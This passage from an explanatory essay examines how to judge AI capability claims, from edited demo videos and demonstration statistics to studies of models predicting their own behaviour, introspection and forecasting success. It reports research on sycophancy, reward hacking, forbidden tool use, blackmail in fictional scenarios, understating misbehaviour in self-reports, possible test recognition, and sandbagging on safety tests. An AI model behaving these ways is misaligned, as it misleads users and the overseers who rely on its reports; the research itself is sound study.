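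Google published these details on the day it released the video. In *How it’s Made*, Chen (2023) explained the prompts, including one for a trick in which a ball is under one of three cups. The prompt gave the starting position, then showed two swaps, each with a written note of where the ball now was. Gemini correctly worked out a third swap from the pictures. Chen added that it "won't always get this challenge right" and that swapping two empty cups sometimes confused it. That remark is more informative about the model's reliability than the successful trick, although Chen gave no failure rate.

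The video's notices covered only its speed and length. The law firm Kelley Drye describes one at the start, "Sequences shortened throughout", and another below the video, which viewers could read only after pressing a "more" button. Google defended the video by saying that the prompts and outputs were real. *Google VP Sissie Hsiao* (Robison, 2023) reported in its headline that Hsiao, a vice-president, called the video "completely real" apart from some shortening. Gemini did produce the answers, which is evidence that it could interpret those pictures with those hints, but not that it could follow a live conversation, which is what most viewers would have thought they were watching.

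In 2024 the National Advertising Division, an American advertising watchdog, opened an inquiry into whether the video accurately depicted Gemini's performance. Google agreed to remove the video from search results, but it remains available alongside the post explaining how Google made it. The Division never ruled on the claims, according to BBB National Programs' *Following National Advertising Division Inquiry, Google Voluntarily Unlists Video* (2024).

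### What five successes can establish

Suppose a system completes five tasks out of five without hidden help. How much this shows depends on who picked the tasks. If they are a random draw from the jobs a customer wants done, and the system's true success rate on such jobs is p, the chance of five successes is p⁵. That chance is about 59% for a system with a 90% success rate, 8% for one with a 60% rate, and 3% for one with a 50% rate.

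A standard way to set a lower limit is to rule out every rate at which a result this good would happen less than 5% of the time. The limit is the rate at which p⁵ equals 0.05:

p = 0.05^(1/5) ≈ 0.55

Even if nobody hand-picked the tasks, five successes in a row are compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a system that fails 45% of the time. Longer runs without a failure lower this maximum failure rate, but slowly.

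| Successes in a row | Lowest compatible success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |

The calculation treats the five tasks as independent. Five nearly identical spreadsheets would be weaker evidence, because a system that can handle one can probably handle them all.

If the company selected the successes shown in a demonstration, they set no useful lower limit on the system's success rate. A system that succeeds on only 20% of its attempts has about a 1 in 3,000 chance of five successes in a row. But if the makers of a video allow up to ten takes for each of five tasks, the chance of at least one good take per task is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%, and the chance of a good take for all five is 57%. With unlimited takes, any system with some chance of success on each task will eventually produce all five. A viewer who doesn't know the number of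 takes can't calculate the success rate from the video.

A live demonstration rules out retakes, but the presenters still choose the tasks. Staff could try twenty tasks the day before, find five that work every time, and present only those. The audience would see a perfect score from a system that reliably handles only a quarter of the tasks tried. The demonstration would still show that the system can do those five tasks, which may be important if no earlier system could.

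Failed demonstrations need similar caution. Huamani's *OpenAI CEO announces new AI agent and avoids mention of security concerns* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, introduced agents called Dots in September 2026 as "remarkably capable, always-on". The American Bazaar's *OpenAI's new AI agent has a 'slow morning'* (2026) reports that they stumbled in a live demonstration. This is embarrassing for OpenAI, which presumably chose the tasks, but it is little evidence of the agents' success rate. A system that succeeds at 95% of tasks will fail at least once in about 23% of five-task demonstrations.

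### Rates from repeated tests

A claim of competence can be checked once it includes a specific task, a success rate and a date. But the success rate can mean different things, as Google researchers showed with a benchmark of questions that are easy for people. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts, in groups of four closely related prompts. One prompt shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

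The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required them to succeed consistently across repeated tries and related prompts, the average fell to 85.8%. When one success in several tries was enough, all five scored 100%. A video with retakes shows that a model can succeed once in several tries, but a business that runs the same job every day needs it to succeed consistently.

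The difference was far larger for some weaker models. Twelve representative models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all scored at least 98.5% on the generous measure, but their consistency scores ranged from 92.4% down to 18.6%. With enough takes, a video could show even the least consistent model performing almost flawlessly.

Small error rates also add up within a single job. A model that gets each step right 97% of the time, with independent errors, will finish a twenty-step job without a mistake only 54% of the time.

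Humanity's First Exam also selects its prompts, but for failure rather than success. Each family of prompts grew from one that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four tries, and on which reviewers thought a failure would look absurd. The same models would therefore probably score higher on easy questions in general. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so a presenter who kept to text would avoid most of these failures.

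*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests a much broader claim, that AI agents can do the work of freelancers. It uses 240 projects in fields including architecture, game development, product design and data analysis, most of them bought from freelancers who had already completed them. Half took the professional more than 11.5 hours, and the median price was $200. An agent receives the client's brief and files, and human evaluators compare its work with the professional's. The agent succeeds if its work meets the brief at least as well as the professional's and a reasonable client would accept it.

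In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, or about six. A demonstration using five of those would have looked perfect, even though the agent failed at nearly everything else. Mazeika and colleagues also saw steady progress when they compared the agents with one another, although all of them fell well short of the human professionals. "AI agents can't do freelance projects" was a fair summary of those results, but applying it to later agents would require a new test.

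Mazeika and colleagues keep 230 of the projects private for scoring. If an agent succeeded on 40% of them, sampling error alone would make the score uncertain by about six percentage points either way. By comparison, five unselected successes are consistent with a success rate anywhere from 55% to 100%. The score still wouldn't cover all remote work, because the index leaves out back-end software development, projects that involve dealing with other people, and work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. A company that wants an agent to negotiate with suppliers would need a different test.

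## Whether models know themselves better than they know AI in general

Suppose a model describes itself as better at summarising contracts than at counting the clauses in them, and tests confirm this. This description may come from self-knowledge, or from training text that presents AI assistants as generally good at summarising and bad at counting. It is accurate either way, but the source matters when a user needs to know how this model differs from others, for instance when choosing between two products.

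A comparison can reveal where the answer came from, even though a closer reading can't. If a model has self-knowledge, its answers about itself should predict its behaviour better than its answers about AI assistants in general or another model's answers do. Blandfort and Pawar made both comparisons in September 2026, in a study much larger than earlier work on the question.

### Nine behaviours and fifteen ways to predict them

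The study covers nine evaluations, most of them of behaviour that a developer would want to prevent.

| Evaluation | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|
| Capability | Correct answers to multiple-choice questions on an academic subject |
| Sycophancy | Correct answers that the model abandons when the user insists on another option |
| Reward hacking | Choices of an option the model believes is wrong but that earns more points |
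| DiscrimEval | Differences between demographic groups in favourable decisions, such as granting a loan |
| PropensityBench | Uses of a forbidden tool under growing pressure |
| τ² policy | Changes to airline bookings that the airline's rules forbid |
| τ² transfer | Hand-offs to a human agent in the same airline conversations |
| MASK | Statements under pressure that contradict what the model asserts when asked neutrally |
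| Agentic misalignment | Blackmail, leaks or letting someone die, in fictional company scenarios |

The "twelve models" are nine models from six companies, with three models counted twice because they ran both with and without reasoning (working through a problem in text before answering). Those three, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, are the strongest in the group. The other six are smaller models, such as Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-5.4 nano.

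For each model, Blandfort and Pawar compared fifteen methods of predicting how its behaviour would vary between conditions. Some methods asked the model, giving it only a description of the situation. Others also supplied the model's measured results under other conditions, or the exact test questions. Matching versions asked about "capable AI agents in general", or asked a different model. Two methods ran the model on newly invented scenarios, and one averaged the other models' behaviour.

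Blandfort and Pawar estimated a noise ceiling for each combination of model and evaluation, which is the highest correlation a perfect predictor could reach. They dropped combinations where noise outweighed signal. They also dropped nine in which the model never showed the behaviour, because there was no variation to predict.

A researcher who tries many wordings may also find one that works by luck. To guard against this, Blandfort and Pawar chose their prompts using one part of each evaluation and kept the rest for a single final test. For example, they used 34 of the 57 academic subjects for development and the other 23 for the test. They also wrote down thirteen predictions in advance. Nine held exactly, one held in part and three failed. One failure concerned Capability and PropensityBench, where apparent self-knowledge disappeared in the test data.

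### Taking the self out of the question

The scores below are correlations between predicted and measured rates. The middle column averages over all the evaluations to which the method applied.

| Basis of the prediction | All evaluations | Capability only |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation, model asked about itself | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Same description, model asked about AI agents in general | 0.16 | 0.10 |
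| The model's own past results, read by the model | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| The same past results, read by another model | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| Exact test questions, model asked about itself | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| Exact test questions, model asked about AI agents in general | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Exact test questions, average of other models' answers about themselves | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| Average of other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 | 0.83 |

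When a model was given only a description, its account of itself was almost useless. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, predicted that it would give in to a user's pushback 0% of the time on every academic subject, and it predicted the same for AI assistants in general. It did give in, more often on some subjects than on others. The average behaviour of the other models predicted this variation with a correlation of 0.37.

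Giving the models the exact test questions raised the correlation from 0.04 to 0.24, but they did no better when asked about themselves than when asked about AI agents in general. The correlation for agents in general was 0.28, and the difference is well within the statistical uncertainty.

In Blandfort and Pawar's tests, models made no better use of their own past results than outsiders did. Claude Sonnet 4, which wasn't one of the models under test, made better predictions from the same records than they did. That could have been because Claude Sonnet 4 reads data better, so Blandfort and Pawar also had each of the six smaller models read every model's record. The correlation averaged 0.24 when a model read its own record and 0.25 when it read another's.

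Other models' answers described a model better, with a score of 0.35, than its own answers did, though part of that lead probably comes from averaging, which cancels out the errors of individual models. A fairer test compares one model's answers about itself with its own behaviour and with other models' behaviour. The correlations were 0.27 for its own behaviour and 0.25 for other models'. (The 0.27 differs slightly from the table's 0.24 because this test skips constant predictions.) A model with real self-knowledge should show a much wider gap.

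Blandfort and Pawar found a small exception. After they removed whatever the other models' behaviour could predict, answers based on the exact questions still had a correlation of 0.12 with what was left, mostly from DiscrimEval and Sycophancy. This could be a trace of self-knowledge. It could equally come from reading the questions carefully and noticing something the group average missed, and their method gives credit for either.

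Stronger models did not describe themselves detectably better. On the four evaluations that allowed a comparison, self-reports from the three frontier models scored 0.02 higher than those from the smaller ones, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.12 to 0.17. That interval is wide enough to include a modest improvement with scale. All the models are older than Claude Fable 5.2, but its poor estimate of its own abilities in Variengien's quick experiment gives no sign that the newest models describe themselves accurately.

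### Where there is little self-knowledge to find

Capability is the evaluation closest to the question "What are you good at?", and it needs separate treatment because models' results on it are so similar. If nearly all models score lower on abstract algebra than on geography, a model can describe itself correctly using only general knowledge of AI systems.

Blandfort and Pawar estimate how much of the variation in a behaviour belongs to the individual model:

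Model-specific share = 1 − (r/c)²

Here r is the correlation between a model's measured rates and the average of the other models' rates, and c is the noise ceiling. On Capability, r/c is about 0.98, which leaves a share of about 0.04 that the other models' average doesn't explain. Even a model with perfect knowledge of that share could hardly improve on general knowledge, so the near-tie between 0.43 and 0.40 on this evaluation is weak evidence that self-knowledge is absent.

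Given only the name of a subject, the models could barely tell which subjects they would do well on, scoring 0.06, even though other models' results predicted this with a correlation of 0.83. General knowledge of which subjects are hard for AI would have been enough, so the models either lacked it or failed to apply it. Published results for similar models are a much better guide to which subjects a model is strong in than the model's own answer.

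DiscrimEval gives a better test of self-knowledge, because its model-specific share is about 0.76. Each condition involves a single decision, and the model has all the information relevant to it. Even so, the models scored 0.26 both when asked about themselves and when asked about AI agents in general.

The share is higher still, about 0.97, for breaking the airline's rules. Poor predictions are harder to interpret here, because the models saw only the opening of conversations that could run to forty steps, and the predictions for each model covered only seven conditions. A poor prediction might reflect the difficulty of foreseeing a long conversation as much as a lack of self-knowledge.

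Running a model on substitute scenarios, which another model wrote from the same descriptions, predicted its behaviour in the real evaluations poorly, with a correlation of only 0.14. The exception was Agentic misalignment, where the correlation was 0.56 and this method predicted behaviour better than all the others.

### A bias in the model's favour

Models gave more flattering predictions when asked about "you" than when asked about AI agents in general. On the six evaluations where a high rate means harmful behaviour, they predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves from a description and 9 points lower from the exact test questions. On Capability, where a higher score is better, they predicted accuracy 7 points higher for themselves from a description and 2 points higher from the exact questions. The wording had almost no effect on DiscrimEval, where neither a higher nor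 a lower figure is flattering in itself because it measures a difference between groups.

This pattern rules out the explanation that models simply tend to give low numbers about themselves. The average errors show that the answer about AI in general isn't always closer to the truth. The figures below are predicted rates minus measured rates, in percentage points, for questions that gave only a description.

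| Behaviour | Error when asked about itself | Error when asked about AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Abandoning a correct answer | −8 | +5 |
| Reward hacking | −2 | +31 |
| Using forbidden tools | −42 | −35 |
| Lying under pressure | −34 | −19 |
| Answering correctly | −8 | −15 |

Models' flattering predictions about their own reward hacking were nearly right on average, but they greatly overestimated how often AI agents in general would do it. Models also rated their own accuracy above that of their peers, yet these self-ratings were 8 points too low. A model can therefore rate itself above other AI systems and still underestimate itself, which agrees with Variengien's finding that recent models underestimate their benchmark scores.

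Asking models about AI agents in general, rather than about themselves, cut the average understatement from 19 points to 7 across all the evaluations. But the typical error, ignoring its direction, was 27 points for AI agents and 25 for the model itself. The general question can therefore serve as a practical remedy for the bias, but it doesn't make the errors smaller.

The six smaller models' answers suggest where the bias comes from. About 72% of their answers about themselves were exactly zero, compared with 49% when the same questions were about a typical assistant. The models seem to answer "Would you do this?" with a statement of policy, such as "I would not", even when the prompt asks for a number out of 100. When the question is about a typical assistant, they estimate frequency instead. In one case the model reasoned that such an assistant would give heavy weight to the user's confidence,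 and predicted that it would always give in.

Blandfort and Pawar added this analysis after seeing the test results, so it needs confirmation on new data. Their advice not to take reassurance from a model's "I would not" is cautious enough to follow in the meantime.

### Ignorance or concealment

A model that gives flattering answers about itself might know how it behaves and hide it, which the study calls strategic misreporting. If so, the low correlations would reflect dishonesty rather than poor self-knowledge.

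Survey researchers address this problem with the list experiment. Half the respondents see a list of harmless behaviours, and the other half see the same list with one embarrassing item added. Everyone reports only how many items apply to them. The difference between the two averages estimates how common the embarrassing behaviour is, and no respondent has to admit to it. Blandfort and Pawar tried this with the six smaller models on four evaluations, with a hundred runs per condition. The estimated rates had a correlation of 0.00 with measured behaviour (95% confidence interval −0.09 to 0.10). Promising anonymity did not stop the models' denials either.

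Other results show that a question's phrasing can affect what a model will admit. On PropensityBench, every model gave the same flat denial when asked how often it would use a forbidden tool. Llama 4 Maverick stopped denying it when the prompt used slang and added that models do this all the time, and its answers then correlated with its behaviour at 0.47. The same prompt did not have this effect on the other models. When models had to choose which of two situations was more likely to make them misbehave, their answers also showed some correlation with their behaviour on this benchmark (0.21).

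More explicit questions made the denials worse. When given a loose description of reward hacking, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite predicted that it would do it 75% of the time. Its average prediction fell to zero once the prompt spelled out that this meant picking a wrong answer for points.

So the models suppress some information, at least on topics that sound incriminating. It is less clear that they suppress knowledge about themselves, because most of what they say once they stop denying it is equally true of other models. Their self-reports on capability suggest that they lack self-knowledge rather than hide it. Those reports were about as poor as the ones on other topics, even though a model has little obvious reason to hide that it is worse at one academic subject than another.

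Neither argument is conclusive. An invented answer, a sincere answer copied from descriptions of other systems, and a consistent lie can all look the same in a transcript. Blandfort and Pawar acknowledge that their tests cannot fully separate ignorance from strategic misreporting. They also couldn't check whether models recognised the public evaluations as tests and behaved better than usual. Both versions of GPT-5.5 and of Claude Sonnet 5 took no misaligned action in any of the 24 Agentic misalignment conditions, which could mean that they are safe or that they recognised the test.

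### Training a model on its own record

If ordinary training doesn't give a model self-knowledge, a developer could try to teach it directly. Blandfort and Pawar measured how much more often each of four models endorsed a behaviour when endorsing it meant answering "yes" than when it meant answering "no". Models differ widely in this habit, so general knowledge of AI is little help in predicting it. They then trained each model further on a small set of examples, a process called fine-tuning, to state its own measured rates of answering "yes".

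All four became much better at predicting the habit on new topics. But the training examples described the model before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning changed its behaviour. The same internal numbers produce both a model's answers and its descriptions of them, so adjusting those numbers to improve the descriptions also changes the answers.

After training, Qwen2.5 72B's predictions fit its old behaviour, which the training examples came from, better (a correlation of 0.95) than its new behaviour (0.85). Llama 3.3 70B changed the most, and its predictions happened to fit its new behaviour better (0.93) than its old (0.74). Scoring against the training examples would therefore have overstated Qwen's self-knowledge and understated Llama's. Gemma 4 31B barely changed, so its predictions fit both about equally well.

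A developer could measure the changed model and train it again, hoping that its description would eventually match its behaviour. Gemma came close after one round. The larger obstacle is that a model that had learned to predict its yes-and-no habits showed no consistent improvement in predicting its sycophancy or accuracy.

Self-reports improved for all four models on DiscrimEval, but training had also made three of them behave more like other models, which would raise the score of any generic description. Blandfort and Pawar corrected for changes in how closely each model resembled the others and found that some gain remained for all four.

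### The case for introspection

Experiments suggest, however, that models can introspect, meaning that they have access to facts about their own states that an outsider with the same text would lack. In a 2024 experiment that *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes, Felix Binder and colleagues fine-tuned a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and trained a second model on records of how the first one behaved. The first model still predicted its own behaviour more accurately than the second model did, which suggests that it was using information the records didn't contain.

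The questions in this experiment concern the reply to a single prompt, such as what its second word would be. A model could answer by working out internally what it would write and then reporting a feature of that. This counts as privileged access because an outsider can't do it, but it is closer to rehearsing a reply than to knowing one's own tendencies. When Blandfort and Pawar gave Llama 3.3 70B similar training, its accuracy on such single-prompt questions rose from 46% to 74%, but the correlation between its self-reports and its behaviour across situations barely changed, going from 0.18 to 0.19.

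Privileged access is sometimes missing where one might expect it. *Agentic Large Language Models* contrasts the Binder result with a 2025 study by Song and colleagues, who asked models whether sentences were grammatical and compared the answers with the probabilities the models assigned to those sentences. A model's answers tracked its own probabilities no better than they tracked other models' probabilities.

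Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, took a more direct approach in 2025, which Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026) likens to "targeted digital neurosurgery". As a model processes text, it computes large sets of numbers called activations, and particular patterns in them correspond to particular concepts. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Lindsey obtained a pattern for "all caps" by recording a model's activations on text in capitals and subtracting its activations on a control prompt. He then added the pattern to the model's activations while asking the model whether it noticed an injected thought.

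Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought and connected it with loudness or shouting. It reported this at once, before it had written anything from which it could have worked out that something was odd. With the best settings, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 detected and named injected concepts in about 20% of trials.

Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to ordinary use. He inserted the word "bread" into a model's reply where it made no sense. When asked about it, the model replied that the word was an accident. He then repeated the test, but added the pattern for "bread" to the model's activations from before the reply. This time the model replied that it had meant to write the word. It seems to have used those earlier activations, and not just the text, to judge whether the word was intended.

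Lindsey describes these abilities as highly unreliable and says they usually fail. Researchers can verify only the detection and the name of the concept, so when a model adds that the thought felt "overly intense", it may be making that up. The injections are also unlike anything that happens to a model in normal use. Still, an outsider could not have worked out which concept he had injected from the prompt or from general knowledge of AI assistants.

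### What the critics found

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) set two conditions for introspection in a strong sense. The model's report must depend on internal states that the input alone doesn't reveal, and the model must represent something about those states instead of merely being affected by them. They illustrate the second condition with a simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed some size. The rule would often be right, but nobody would call it self-awareness.

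Some earlier studies fail even the first condition. In one kind of experiment, researchers sort sentences into two groups according to a model's activations, show the model some examples and ask it to sort new sentences. Singh and colleagues found that a simple classifier did just as well using only the input words, so success doesn't show that a model is reading its own internal state. When they used groups unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the models' accuracy fell almost to the level of always guessing the larger group.

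Concept injection meets the first condition, because the injected pattern isn't in the text. The objection is that the model may notice only that something is unusual. Singh and colleagues tested this with a third kind of trial, in which they left the activations alone and told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. A model that can detect tampering with its activations should be able to tell these trials apart from injections.

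Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B both reproduced the original result, detecting many injections and raising few false alarms. But they also often reported an injected thought when only the prompt had been manipulated. They still couldn't tell injection from manipulation of the text when given a third option for the latter. Llama mostly chose injection, while Qwen tended to answer that nothing had happened.

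This weakens the claim that models monitor their own activations, but as Singh and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't show that they can't. The team also had no access to the Claude models in the original study. The "bread" experiment is harder to explain as a general sense of oddness, because the injection made the model treat an odd word as normal.

Other replications have also had mixed results. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites work by Lederman and Mahowald in which open models detected that something was wrong but often made up the concept involved. *Latent Introspection* (2026) found that results depend heavily on the prompt. Llama 70B was 75% accurate without a background document and 38% accurate after reading one favourable to AI introspection. The same document made Qwen 32B more accurate.

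Post-training can also hide an ability. Lindsey found that some older Claude models tended to decline the task, and versions trained to avoid refusals did better. A model's denial that it can observe its own states is therefore no better evidence than its claim that it can.

In *LLM Introspection* (December 2026), Shiller reviewed a year of this research and repeated the experiments on a wide range of models. He calls the results "fairly messy" and concludes that other explanations can account for much of what looks like introspection. The most plausible candidates for real introspection are models that only their developers can examine from the inside, and he thinks it is now up to researchers with that access to show that their models are different.

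### Noticing a state and knowing a success rate

Even if Claude Opus 4.1 did observe its own activations, as the most generous reading has it, it would have known about only one event during one reply. A success rate, such as "I get 70% of tax questions right", covers thousands of questions that the model is not currently answering, and nothing in its activations during a single reply tallies those results.

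Blandfort and Pawar offer a hypothesis to explain their training results. When a model is about to answer a prompt, the activations that produce the answer already contain information about it, so training only has to connect that information to a report. But the model has no separate record of how often it does something across many situations, only the tendency to do it. Training can teach the model a rate for a particular family of questions, but that figure has to come from outside the model and won't help with other families. The hypothesis would be weakened if someone could read a model's success rates directly from its activations, a test Blandfort and Pawar leave to future work.

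Whether a model's answer is correct also depends on facts outside the model. A model could accurately report that an answer came easily, but the answer could still be wrong because the training text was wrong. To estimate from that ease how likely the answer is to be correct, the model would need information about how often its easy answers have been correct, much as a student learns from marked exams which kind of confidence to trust.

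Models have internal signals that help predict whether they will succeed at the task in front of them, and introspection might one day let them report those signals faithfully. But a general claim such as "I am good at tax questions" would still require collecting the signals over a representative sample of tax questions and checking them against the correct answers. A developer with that sample and those answers could measure the success rate directly, without asking the model.

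## Forecasts of success before a task is attempted

Forecasting success is less demanding for a model than describing its abilities in general, because a forecast concerns a single task. Researchers show the model the task and ask for the probability that it will succeed, then have it attempt the task separately.

Prompts that ask for a forecast need to be worded with some care. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) told models not to solve the problem, only to predict whether they could, and to reply with just a percentage. They also warned that the model might have to solve the problem later, and that failing then would be "a very costly mistake". They meant the warning to encourage careful estimates without explicitly telling the models to avoid overconfidence.

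Forecasts are harder to measure in reasoning models. Given a short programming task, such a model could write the whole program in its hidden reasoning before estimating how likely the program is to work. That estimate would be confidence in a finished answer, not a forecast. Barkan and colleagues therefore set the reasoning allowance to zero for every reasoning model in their two experiments on short tasks. This solved the problem, but it meant testing those models in a mode that many customers would not choose for difficult work.

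The other way to keep a model from solving a task while forecasting is to use tasks too long to finish in that time. Barkan and colleagues did this in a third experiment, on how an agent's forecasts change as it works. That experiment belongs with reports on work in progress.

### Forecasts on 1,140 coding tasks

The first experiment used BigCodeBench, a benchmark of 1,140 tasks that each require a short Python program. Barkan and colleagues tested models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families and ranked the models in each family by general capability, measured by their average score on four benchmarks.

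Every model overestimated its success rate, but most still ranked the tasks better than chance, giving somewhat higher forecasts to the ones they went on to solve. Among the Claude models, overconfidence fell with every step up in capability, and AUROC, which measures how well the forecasts ranked the tasks, tended to rise. The Llama and GPT models showed no such trend. However, the Claude models' AUROC started low, and most of them ranked the tasks less well than several Llama and GPT models did.

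Barkan and colleagues had no human programmers to compare with the models. They cite a study by Trent Cash and colleagues, in which people and models forecast their own success on trivia and on interpreting hand-drawn pictures. The models' AUROC in that study was similar to the values on the coding tasks, and typically as good as people's or better. A model's weak forecast may therefore be no worse than a human colleague's.

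The newest models in the experiment were GPT 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from late 2025. Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, later tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on short-answer questions. Their forecasts had an average AUROC of 0.61 on factual questions, 0.61 on mathematics and 0.73 on logic. Guessing would score 0.5. These questions differ too much from the BigCodeBench tasks to show whether newer models forecast better than older ones, but their forecasts could clearly still improve a lot.

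### Acting on a forecast

Forecasts matter most when a failed attempt causes a loss. In their second experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered each model a series of nine contracts, each to write a program. The model earned a dollar for a correct program and lost a dollar for an incorrect one. For each contract, it stated its probability of success and accepted or declined. If it accepted, it wrote the program and was told the result, which stayed in the conversation for the remaining contracts. It received no feedback on contracts it declined.

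The tasks came from a pool of 271 that all the models had solved and a pool of 193 that all of them had failed. (GPT 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out after the pools were made, so for those models Barkan and colleagues replaced the tasks that didn't fit.) Nine contracts, each either solvable or unsolvable, can come in 2⁹ = 512 orders. Every model went through all 512, so exactly half the contracts were solvable. Since the same tasks were solvable for every model, a model could have told them apart from the unsolvable ones using general knowledge of which tasks are hard for AI, without knowing anything particular about itself.

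A model with probability p of success can expect to earn p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 dollars from a contract, so if it cares only about average profit it should accept whenever p is above one half. Accepting everything earns nothing on average, and so does declining everything. A perfect forecaster would accept the solvable half and average 50 cents per contract. In general:

Expected profit per contract = ½ × (share of solvable contracts accepted − share of unsolvable contracts accepted)

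GPT 4.1 barely changed its forecasts or its acceptance rate over the nine contracts, and its profit stayed close to zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 began accepting far fewer contracts, and its profit rose. By the fifth contract it was accepting about half, as a perfect forecaster would.

Sonnet 3.5 did this without getting better at telling solvable contracts from unsolvable ones, since its AUROC didn't improve. When a model accepts almost all contracts of both kinds, the two shares in the formula cancel. Once it turns down more contracts, any ability it has to tell them apart starts to increase its earnings. A model that accepted 65% of the solvable contracts and 35% of the unsolvable ones would take half the contracts offered and earn 15 cents per contract.

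The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT 4.5 also became much more profitable. Again, more capable models did not reliably do better. Claude Opus 4 did worse than all the Sonnet models, and several smaller models got worse at ranking the contracts as they went along. Every model was still overconfident on the ninth contract, with an average forecast above the true rate of 50%.

It is unclear how much the successful models learned from their losses. The system prompt for every model included a statement that accepting a contract and failing "indicates that you were overconfident", and an instruction to be more judicious afterwards. Sonnet 3.5 may have learned from its results, or it may have followed that instruction more closely than GPT 4.1 did.

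Barkan and colleagues also checked whether the models' decisions agreed with their forecasts. They grouped the contracts by how much money the model had at the time, and looked for a cut-off in each group such that the model accepted above it and declined below it. Nearly all the decisions fitted. A cut-off also reveals how heavily a model weighs losses, because at the cut-off it should be indifferent between accepting and declining:

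c × u(w + 1) + (1 − c) × u(w − 1) = u(w)

Here c is the cut-off, w is the money earned so far and u(w) is how much the model values having it. Suppose a model that has made no profit yet accepts a task only if it forecasts a chance of success above 80%. Setting u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1 gives 0.8 + 0.2 × u(−1) = 0, so u(−1) = −4, and losing a dollar counts four times as much as gaining one. All the models were risk-averse in this sense, with cut-offs above 50%, which made up for some of their overconfidence.

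The decisions were thus roughly rational given the forecasts, though the forecasts were too high. Barkan and colleagues take this agreement between forecasts and decisions as a sign that the stated percentages reflect something that guides the models' behaviour. That may be right, but the models had to write the forecast and then the decision on one line. A model that has just written "30%" is likely to write "NO" next to stay consistent, even if the percentage doesn't reflect anything that otherwise guides its behaviour.

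Some researchers worry that a model could deliberately underperform on a safety test to hide what it can do, which is known as sandbagging. Overconfidence may make this easier to detect, because a model must accurately predict which questions it can answer to hit a chosen score. Suppose a model aims for 40% and predicts that it could get 80% by trying. It tries on half the questions and gets the rest wrong on purpose. If its real success rate is 60%, it will score 30%. Barkan and colleagues expected the models of 2025 to undershoot by enough for testers to notice, though this protection would disappear if forecasts became accurate.

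### One hundred open conjectures

A model forecasting its success on an open problem in mathematics cannot rely on having seen the solution. In August 2026 Khaitan and colleagues asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra for 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, which uses differential equations to study curved spaces. They asked for half to be little known and half moderately well known, and for the model to list only conjectures that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of proving or disproving in one or two focused sessions. The model then stated a probability for each. Over the next three weeks, copies of the model worked on all 100, with access to the literature and computing tools, and checked one another's arguments.

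Khaitan and colleagues removed 13 entries from the analysis. Eight were conjectures that had been settled before the model gave its probabilities. Published work had settled six, and the model had solved the other two while drawing up the list, as a reasoning model might solve a coding task while forecasting. Three entries didn't state a clear true-or-false question. In the last two, the wording left out a condition, and the model had answered the question as written without solving the problem mathematicians cared about. The removals make little difference to the result. On the uncorrected list, the model had 13 successes out of 100, with a mean forecast of 0.624.

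The mean forecast for the remaining 87 conjectures was 0.617, which implies that the model would resolve about 54 of them. It resolved nine, or 10%.

| Forecast | Conjectures | Mean forecast | Resolved | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 | 5% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 | 5% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 | 18% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 | 38% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0 | 0% |

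The forecasts were too high in every band, so the expected calibration error, 0.513, was almost the same as the overconfidence. The Brier score was 0.351. The model would have scored 0.25 by answering 50% every time, and about 0.09 by answering 10% every time.

The model did better at ranking the conjectures, with an AUROC of 0.714. It resolved 4 of the 17 conjectures to which it had given at least a 75% chance of success (24%), compared with 5 of the other 70 (7%). A mathematician who could make only 17 attempts would have done well to start with the conjectures the model rated highest, and a record of past results could help correct the percentages.

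Nine successes are not many to judge a ranking by, though. If the forecasts had been unrelated to the outcomes, a random 17 of the 87 conjectures would have included at least four of the nine successes about 7% of the time. The usual formula for the uncertainty of an AUROC gives a 95% interval from roughly 0.5 to 0.9. The successes weren't independent either, since one argument settled two linked conjectures and another settled three. The evidence for the ranking is promising, but much weaker than the overwhelming evidence that the probabilities were far too high.

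In many of the errors, the model reduced a conjecture to a simpler statement and treated the reduction as nearly a proof. It gave its highest forecast, 90%, to a conjecture about minimal hypersurfaces, which are higher-dimensional relatives of soap films. That conjecture reduced to a family of inequalities that the model could not prove. Mathematicians make this mistake too, and Khaitan and colleagues remark that some have spent years on problems with no end in sight.

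The design has a selection problem, because the model chose the conjectures and kept only those it rated at 50% or more. Picking the highest forecasts from a large set also tends to pick those that are too high by chance. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving each of 1,000 conjectures, but it forecasts 60% for 100 of them and about 4.4% for the other 900. Its average forecast is correct at 10%, but its forecasts for the 100 it keeps are 50 percentage points too high.

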